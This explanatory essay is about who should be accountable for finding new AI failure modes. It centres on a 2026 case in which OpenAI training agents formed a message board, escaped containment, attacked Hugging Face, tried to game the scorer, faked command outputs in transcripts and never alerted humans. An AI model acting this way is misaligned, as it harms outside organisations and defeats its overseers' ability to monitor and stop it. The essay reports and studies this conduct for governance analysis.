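# Accountability for the Continuing Search for AI Failure Modes

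## What it means to be accountable for finding AI failures

AI systems fail in ways their makers did not foresee, and these failures change as the systems grow more capable. A failure mode is a way an AI system, or the arrangement meant to control it, can go wrong. For example, a model invents a legal citation, an agent deletes the wrong files, or an alarm no longer goes off when it should. Most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. These policies deal mainly with failures that somebody has already thought of. Somebody also has to look for the rest, and it is much less settled who should be accountable for that search and for what the company does with the results.

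Suppose a tester at such a company is running routine trials of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. She notices that the agent has begun to leave short notes in code comments, and that later sessions of the same agent read the notes and act on them. Nothing has broken. The company's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but not agents that pass messages to their later sessions. The notes may be a harmless habit learned from human programmers, who often leave them, or they may be a way around the rule that each session starts afresh. Who has to record this, who decides whether it matters, who can stop the agent that afternoon if it does, and whom will the board ask in six months if nobody did?

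### Four tasks behind one word

What is usually called oversight includes at least four tasks. Someone searches for failures, someone judges how much a finding matters, and someone acts on that judgement by fixing the model, restricting it or stopping the work. Someone is also accountable for whether the other three tasks are done.

The first three have a fair amount of theory behind them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, with each step requiring quite different conditions to go well. Monitoring fails when the relevant signal doesn't reach the overseer or means nothing to her, while intervention fails when she lacks the permission, skill or courage to act. Standard risk management divides the work in much the same way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues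 (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, separate identifying a risk from analysing it, evaluating whether it is acceptable and mitigating it. Researchers who study how people supervise machinery also distinguish failing to notice a fault from failing to respond to it, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents whose tools break.

A company can therefore be good at one task and bad at the next. If the tester mentions the notes in a chat channel and colleagues only react with a thumbs-up, the company has found a failure but nobody has started judging it. Answering for the work differs from the other three tasks because it involves both whoever did the work and someone entitled to ask about it. Neither scheme includes a step for this.

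### Responsible and accountable

From here on, being responsible for work means having the task of doing it. Being accountable means having to answer for whether the work was done and whether anyone acted on it, with consequences if not. In the invented case, the tester is responsible for running trials, a second employee for the software that monitors agents, and a third for the agent's permissions. All three can do their jobs properly and still nobody may act on the finding, because following up on it is not part of any of their jobs and nobody has to explain why it was dropped. Adding people does not necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues listed every role in an example of AI-assisted hiring and found two formally designated overseers, with a risk that each would leave a problem to the other.

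Frontier developers' public documents have gaps of this kind. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) built a composite developer from published safety frameworks, technical reports and legislation, then asked who performs each of the actions that should keep internal AI agents under control. The technical measures (access controls, restricted execution environments, monitoring and code review) were well described, but four actions had no named owner: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk (with quarterly summaries), pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. The documents also identified who could expand a deployment but not who could narrow it. The paper does not claim that companies lack people in these roles, since they may have assigned them without saying so publicly. Its composite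 describes no single firm, and its finding covers only what an outsider could check in the first half of 2026. Still, risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to duties under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, so an outsider ought to be able to see who is responsible for at least those.

A person can be accountable for a failure without being to blame for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. A person is answerable if others may demand her reasons, and she can be blameworthy only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. On their account, she stays answerable even for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, provided she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. This fits the search for unknown failures rather well, because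 others can fairly ask a safety lead where she looked even when it would be unfair to blame her for missing something unimaginable.

Whether one person should be accountable is a harder question. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes governance frameworks that make a named person accountable for a system's risks, and defends the practice by arguing that a guardrail or a checklist achieves little when no one inside the process has to live up to it. Baum and colleagues argue that holding one more person responsible does not reduce anyone else's responsibility, so the person who deploys an agent and the company that supplied it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If they are right, making sure someone is accountable does not require choosing only one person, though somebody then has to decide who is asked first. Their argument is about an individual who supervises her own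 agents, and they say it needs further work before it can apply to institutions.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that nobody is responsible for what a learning system does. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, that systems that learn weaken both, and that society must therefore give up either the systems or the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, in people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, in public bodies' duty to explain themselves to citizens, and in "active responsibility", where the people who build or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. They note that companies and bureaucracies created gaps in culpability even without AI, which is known as the problem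 of many hands. A formal result suggests that eliminating gaps can have drawbacks. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Braham and van Hees showed, for one class of group decisions, that a procedure with neither gaps nor "fragmentation" of responsibility must be a dictatorship. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of opinions about how bad the problem is, from fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept itself is defective. One AI engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) said that with probabilistic systems it is "difficult to point the finger at someone". That difficulty concerns responsibility for outcomes. A company can still assign the duty to search for new failures beforehand, and whether anyone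 searched last month and what became of the findings are ordinary facts about the organisation.

### Why the list of failures keeps changing

Even if a company assigned all four tasks, its list of failure modes would keep changing. The most obvious reason is that more capable models can fail in ways that older ones were too weak to. Carlucci and colleagues describe how, when a company swaps in a new model internally, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitors remain tuned to its predecessor. The list can also change for a model that has already been tested, because evaluators may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

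New tools and uses can cause new failures even when the model hasn't changed. A chatbot can write a wrong sentence, but an agent with access to a database can also delete it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds planning and action failures to its catalogue for agents. In a red-teaming study cited by Baum and colleagues, in which testers deliberately provoked failures, Shapira and colleagues catalogued eleven failure modes in live agents, including reporting a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

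Several agents together can fail where each alone would not. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into 14 modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses their list as a baseline. The headings describe agents that fail to work together. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, was nearly the opposite kind of failure.

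Some newly listed failures are old behaviour that people have come to see differently. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal looks sensible by itself. When it later emerges that the agent has cut a student off from supervision, the research leader realises that she had a rule about that but never wrote it down.

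Nobody would catch this by checking outputs one at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many cases for drift and may retrain the system. An average score is no substitute for systemic oversight. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that 75 per cent accuracy does not show whether the remaining quarter of cases are random slips, one recurring error or a catastrophe, so someone has to read the records. But by the time a pattern shows, the harm has often happened. The tester's company needs both kinds of oversight, probably from different people, because a reviewer who approves code changes one at a time would pass every comment the agent wrote.

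### Three ways of searching for hazards

Past incidents are of limited help in finding new failures. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent whatever drew public attention. They also can't include failures that haven't happened yet. Safety engineers in older industries have methods for imagining failures before they occur, and three of these recur in writing about AI.

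In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break a system into parts and ask how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, and what would catch it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) classifies it as a bottom-up method. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts data, tools, human procedures and governance as parts, so analysts examine an unclear escalation path alongside a software timeout. FMEA tends to miss failures that arise from interactions between working parts, which is why Carlucci and colleagues set it aside. The tester's agent is an example, since its editor, file access and ability to read code all work as designed.

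A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, examines the ways a system could deviate from its intended function, one at a time. The method dates from the 1970s and is common in process industries such as chemicals. A team divides the system into nodes, each with an intended function, and applies a set of guide words to them: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the procedure to systems that learn. If a team applies "as well as" to "the agent writes comments that explain its code", someone may well point out that the comments could also carry messages. But the method needs a clear idea of what each node is for, and a general-purpose model is meant for almost anything. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that a study with a very large or vague boundary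 can give questionable results and produce more deviations than a team can handle. Carlucci and colleagues add that HAZOP does not account for an adversary.

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts map who gives orders to what and which information comes back. They then look for unsafe control actions, such as an order that is never given, is given when it should not be, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon. Carlucci and colleagues mapped a system in which an oversight team, a software engineer and a coding agent sit above the company's codebase. One unsafe control action they found was an order to shut the agent down that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. A slow decision procedure or a warning waiting in a queue can cause this without any component failing.

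STPA comes closest to addressing the tester's problem because it treats a slow committee as a hazard, but it has limitations. Different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The diagram shows controls as designed, and Carlucci and colleagues used another technique, the functional resonance analysis method, to describe how controls weaken in ordinary use as exceptions accumulate and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Analysts also can't draw the diagram properly without knowing who has the authority to stop the agent.

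### Who is who in a frontier developer

Job titles vary between companies, and the division of labour below is only typical. Research and engineering teams train the models and build products on them, and are often the first to see odd behaviour. Safety teams test for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, and usually draft much of the safety framework. Security teams respond to break-ins and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model. Executives decide what to train, when to release it and whether to pause, and they set everyone else's budgets and deadlines. The board oversees the executives but depends heavily on them for information.

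In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the safety team, leadership, and platform and security staff are jointly responsible for setting the agent's permissions, the alert thresholds and the review requirements. These settings govern the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so gradually loosening them weakens all four at once.

Several of these people would have to act on the tester's finding. A safety researcher might assess it, an infrastructure engineer could switch the agent off, and perhaps only an executive could accept a week without the agent. None of their jobs includes responsibility for the whole process.

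There are four main views about who should be accountable for continuing to search for AI failures. Some hold that it should be the developer's own safety teams and executives, since they know the systems best and can act fastest. Others would give the duty to a separate risk and audit function inside the company, following the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and those who independently audit both. Advocates of embedded assessors want outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal models, records or staff, because insiders work for the people whose plans a bad finding would upset. Others think that law and public bodies must assign the duty, because a company can drop any duty it gave itself.

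## Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026, and who acted

In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. An internal team saw some of this happening, much like the invented tester who found an agent leaving notes for its later sessions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest public record of who knew what between these events is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report is the company's account of its own conduct, and there is no second source for most of what its staff knew.

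### From the first notes to the break-in

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a message asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Others found the message and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the store to get onto the open internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. The report does not name the team or say whom it told, if anyone.

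On 27 June a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a systematic probe for open network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and worked out that the agents were using the package store to post messages to one another and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and the agents' activity in the store continued for another week.

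That activity eventually overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. An alert the next day brought responders back, and this time they found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the known vulnerabilities. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. But more than a week after responders had identified the message board, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed, and they did not see why communication between agents mattered. Cyber evaluations started again on 7 July.

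The repair lasted less than two days. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and were exchanging messages by that afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, starts earlier, on 9 July, because it includes a first stage in which the agents moved through other parties' infrastructure. It covers about 17,600 actions.

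Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and about five and a half hours later they began stopping the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and said so publicly on 21 July.

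OpenAI therefore made the connection about 55 days after its internal team first saw the agents on the internet, 23 days after the June alert and 15 days after the July one. The periods from those same events to the start of the break-in on 11 July were 46, 14 and 6 days. These shorter periods matter more, because somebody could still have prevented the break-in during them.

### Which task failed

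Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates let us partly sort these lapses into failures to search, judge, act and answer.

Somebody saw the board in late May, either while looking for problems or by chance. It was about two weeks old by then, so this was fairly quick for a failure mode that nobody had listed. The next step seems to have gone wrong. Nobody may have assessed the sighting, or somebody may have judged it harmless, and the published account doesn't settle which. Either way, it was not treated as an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI "knew" in late May. A team inside OpenAI knew, but apparently not the people who could have changed the July tests.

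But there was also a larger failure to search in the same period. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's reasoning text for signs of unwanted behaviour, on its employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to training and testing. When staff reviewed the reasoning text after the attack, they found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication in that run had stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

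Training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking a task's rules. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward, which reinforced the trick. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, and a person or a monitor could have found it before July.

Doing that at scale is hard. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a *Fortune* article, describes companies running tens of thousands of training exercises at once and relying on other AI models to watch them, while people see mainly that the scores are rising. It also describes a flaw that could be found without monitoring. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the July test's scoring and found that an agent got the same failing mark whether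 it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

The June response is the clearest failure of judgement. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders investigated and got the facts right, including the message board, but they then advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders may have mistaken a port sweep for normal test activity. On-call security engineers know what an intruder looks like, but they may have had no rule for agents that cooperate across test runs that should be isolated from each other. This is consistent with OpenAI's own diagnosis that such behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

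In early July people acted quickly but judged the problem too narrowly. They treated the episode as a software flaw, and their response was sound for that problem, but it did not address the agents' inclination to look for a way out and to tell one another about it. The leaders might have seen this if they had known what the June responders knew. Both the judgement and the way findings were shared were at fault, and both led to the decision to restart the tests.

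From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI failed to detect what its agents were doing. Its report records no internal alert between the restart and 19 July, although agents had returned to the internet within hours of the restart and spent three days inside another company's systems. When Hugging Face then announced an attack by AI agents, the enquiry of 17 July suggests that nobody at OpenAI who read the announcement connected it with the company's own tests. Someone who had seen the May, June and July findings together might well have made the connection.

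Once OpenAI made the connection, it acted on a large scale, but fully stopping a model requires knowing everywhere it is running, and finding everything took time. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of internal research models was shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

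OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline that they could have prevented the breach. Its report does not identify who gave the advice of 27 June, who approved the restart or who should have passed on the May sighting. OpenAI may well be right not to name junior staff in public, but the report also omits the decision-makers' offices and ranks, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had the authority to make those decisions.

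A press report suggests that the problem extended to OpenAI's leadership. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* article of 29 September. According to the *Times*, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. If that is accurate, people with the power to act on the warning weighed it against a launch date. The *Times* saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous and their warning was general. The report doesn't show that any executive knew about the message board.

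Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks the managers should be replaced and the board held liable if it does nothing, but two emails are thin evidence for that conclusion. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that employees had raised the company's lax security with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT, but the example it gives is how many people could read the company's code. Those warnings are some evidence of how OpenAI's leaders receive bad news, but they are not early reports of this failure mode. Outsiders have also begun to demand answers, including Alabama's attorney general, who has sent a subpoena.

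### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days on the premises, under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

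Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for a while before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. Many recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that it should carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

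No agent tried to tell a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, others saw no way to do it, and some reported to the message board instead. The board occasionally worked as a check. One agent asked the others about emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Both were using a computer that agents had hacked. Oversight that relies on agents to report one another would have received no reports from some 1,200 witnesses, although nobody knows how they would have behaved with an obvious place to send a report.

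OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters because a company that treats the incident as stealing answers will look for the next one in the wrong place. When the investigators had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak hour, 97 were labelled as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both motives. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for finding solutions or transcripts. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

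Agents also learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' statement that the altered outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The false entries they caught were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning text usually revealed them. Still, anyone who searches for failures by reading transcripts needs to know whether the transcripts are accurate.

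The investigation also bears on what OpenAI could have known before the test began. ExploitGym's creators had already published a warning that an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. After the attack, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked hardest for a way round them. Reviewing the test for broken tasks would have been an easy way to search for problems beforehand.

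It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI ended the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every important coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues discuss the limits of these findings at length. They could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about, and might conceivably have lied. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the labels for motives.

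The investigation's scope is a more serious limit on what it can show about who knew what. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans for improvement. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not asked to confirm its claims. They did find some support for the earlier dates. One transcript from 26 June shows an agent discovering a message board, and several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. But no outsider has tested the account of what the on-call staff decided on 27 June or what the leaders knew on 5 July, and the evidence about these people comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

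### OpenAI's new incident process

OpenAI's plan of action is mostly technical, but its final part covers who does what. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan and will run all of it from one centre. Each of these changes corresponds to something that went wrong.

OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate test runs, so the message board would have qualified in May. The escalation rules will cover what employees notice as well as what automated monitors flag. OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must join the response, which in June could have meant an alignment researcher working with the on-call security engineer. It will also settle who may pause work, isolate systems and notify those affected, and who may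 approve a restart, as somebody did on 7 July.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring rules. In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, and working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it pages do not respond.

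OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company tested the new system against an incident it already understood. A day's warning is also short compared with the 46 days that the internal team's sighting had provided. Nor does an alert guarantee a pause. On 27 June, competent people investigated an alert and the test continued. The rule about pausing therefore matters more than the monitor's speed, particularly whether staff will obey it when a pause would delay a launch.

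Much of the plan was still unfinished in August. OpenAI "is developing" the severity levels and "will" clarify who decides. The published version makes teams and functions responsible for the work, but it names no office that must answer if the process fails. It mentions an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. Both existed before the incident response changes, and the report doesn't indicate whether either heard about the May or June findings.

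The plan is also weighted towards the failure that has just happened. A trigger for agents passing messages will catch the next message board, but probably not a kind of failure that nobody has listed. OpenAI does promise audits to find new kinds of misaligned behaviour, which come closer to a continuing search, but it says less about how their findings would reach someone who could stop a training run. The company may have put resources behind the repair. One unnamed source told NDTV that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

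### Who noticed first

The Hugging Face attack is much better documented than any similar incident in 2026, but there were many others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, another frontier developer, had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Financiarul, again following *Fortune*, counts more than 100 incidents in which agents left the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside organisations, some of them US government agencies. The table lists the episodes of the OpenAI case separately because different people noticed each one.

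| When | What happened | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI: agents in training use a message board and reach the internet | Developer (an internal team) | August, from OpenAI |
| 26 May | OpenAI: agents use other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in an unrelated training run | Unclear | By 26 August, from OpenAI |
| 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI: agents take administrator rights over the package store | Developer (a monitoring tool, then an outage) | By 26 August, from OpenAI |
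| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI: agents take over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service | Apparently Hugging Face, which contacted Modal | By August |
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI: agents store files in a stranger's account at an unnamed company | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in separate investigations | By 26 August, from OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI: agents compromise Hugging Face | Victim | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
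| 19 July | OpenAI: agents break into OpenAI's own cloud systems | Developer (a monitoring tool) | By 26 August, from OpenAI |
| By July | Anthropic: agents escape test environments to cheat on tasks | Unclear; Anthropic reported the cases | By July |
| By May | Major AI companies: dozens of further incidents | Unclear; METR, an outside evaluator, documented them | May, from METR |
| By October | Several developers: attacks on outside organisations, including US government agencies | Unclear | By October, in the press |

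Any incidents at Google or Meta would be counted in the totals for several companies, which is a weakness of both the table and the public record. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, and point to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. So the message board was probably not peculiar to one company's training.

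The OpenAI episodes show a loose pattern in who noticed first. OpenAI did when agents interfered with its own systems, where it had monitoring and where an outage disrupted its work, and the victim did when agents damaged someone else's. That makes sense, because a developer's tools monitor the developer's network. It also suggests that a company should not treat a lack of alerts as evidence that its agents have done no harm elsewhere. But seven of the table's ten rows come from OpenAI over about ten weeks and are part of much the same chain of events. They show that a developer may learn of its own agents' attack from the victim, but not how often this happens or whether OpenAI is better or worse at noticing than its competitors. OpenAI also has more rows than a company that said little because it published a long report.

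The sample is also biased because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. The share of these that developers caught first may be very different from their share of all incidents. Attacks made in passing on accounts whose owners have no security team are especially likely to be missing.

Severity also matters. The May and June episodes were near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and they became public only because the July attack made OpenAI investigate and explain itself. Without a victim as capable and vocal as Hugging Face, they might have been recorded only in an internal log, or not at all. OpenAI's investigation also found a file that agents had written to the package store on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. Nobody knows how many similar episodes at other companies ended without a victim.

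Wijk and colleagues could estimate what was missing from their own data. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Nobody can run that check on AI incidents in general, because there is no fuller list to sample. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work. A log would still contain only what somebody had noticed, but it would include the cases that ended quietly.

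## The view that developers' own safety teams and executives should be accountable

People who want a developer's own safety teams and executives to be accountable for the search start from the fact that the developer initially holds nearly all the evidence of a new failure. When OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May 2026, the notes were on OpenAI's servers, as was the reasoning text that later showed agents probing their surroundings. Insiders are therefore likely to see odd behaviour first. They know how they trained the model, so they have the best chance of telling a harmless habit from the start of something worse, and they can change the training the same day.

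Some of the newest monitoring can also be done only from inside the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI now requires whenever it applies reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to its most capable models. Classifiers sample the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Running them requires access to the model's inner workings and about 20 per cent more computing power, both of which the company's executives control. Supporters of this view can therefore argue that the people accountable for a dangerous training run should be those with the authority to stop it, since anyone else could do little more than raise concerns.

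The best example of insiders' speed is from 20 September, when a model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI also says its "Control Room" can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. All these figures come from the company, but it is hard to see how an auditor or a government office could respond as quickly.

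Insiders' understanding of their models is less reliable than their access to them. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The people who made that estimate knew the model best. Defenders of the view can reply that outsiders would probably have guessed worse, and they may well be right. But then the argument for making insiders accountable depends on their access, and someone still has to make sure they use it to check models they believe to be harmless.

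### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest chain of command among the leading developers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports or reverse a decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, that leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation.

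OpenAI's framework closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI adds a capability if it meets five criteria. It must have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. Unknown failures are hard to fit to this last criterion, because nobody can have built a way to measure something they haven't thought of.

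OpenAI keeps a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that don't pass the tests but might matter later. It reviews these periodically and sends the results to the advisory group. One category, "undermining safeguards", includes models that collude with the models overseeing them. Agents that pass notes between supposedly isolated test runs come fairly close to that description, and OpenAI published that description more than a year before the message board appeared. But listing a capability mainly commits OpenAI to researching it and, once a model is dangerous enough in a tracked area, to having safeguards that can withstand it, and doesn't oblige anyone to check whether agents in a current training run are doing something similar.

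AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a database entry on the first version of the framework from December 2023, mentions a process for identifying unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues quote the original, which set up a separate stream of work to find new kinds of risk and add them to the framework. They found no equivalent commitment in the 2025 version, though the work may continue. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, gave its preparedness team the job of identifying and forecasting catastrophic risks, and described how staff who monitor its products pass what they learn to the safety teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports on a vacancy for a head of preparedness, who would anticipate potential harms and run the framework. If any single post at OpenAI should carry accountability for risks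 not yet in the framework, this seems the natural one, although the published job description makes its holder responsible for the work without making them accountable for it.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, and describes an incident response plan under which employees can escalate what they notice. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, at about the time an internal team saw agents on the open internet but the sighting was not escalated into an incident. A written escalation route therefore did not guarantee that anyone would use it, or recognise that what they had seen should be escalated. The framework's passages on finding risks and handling incidents refer to "structured processes" and "response teams", but do not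 name an office accountable for either.

Anthropic has come closer to assigning the job to a specific role. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy and its resources and, together with the chief executive, approves decisions on training and release. Anthropic sends the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. It also tells the trust about a decision to release a model before the release, and consults it on changes to the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is supposed to make decisions or check other people's. This matters because someone who approves a release is badly placed to challenge it.

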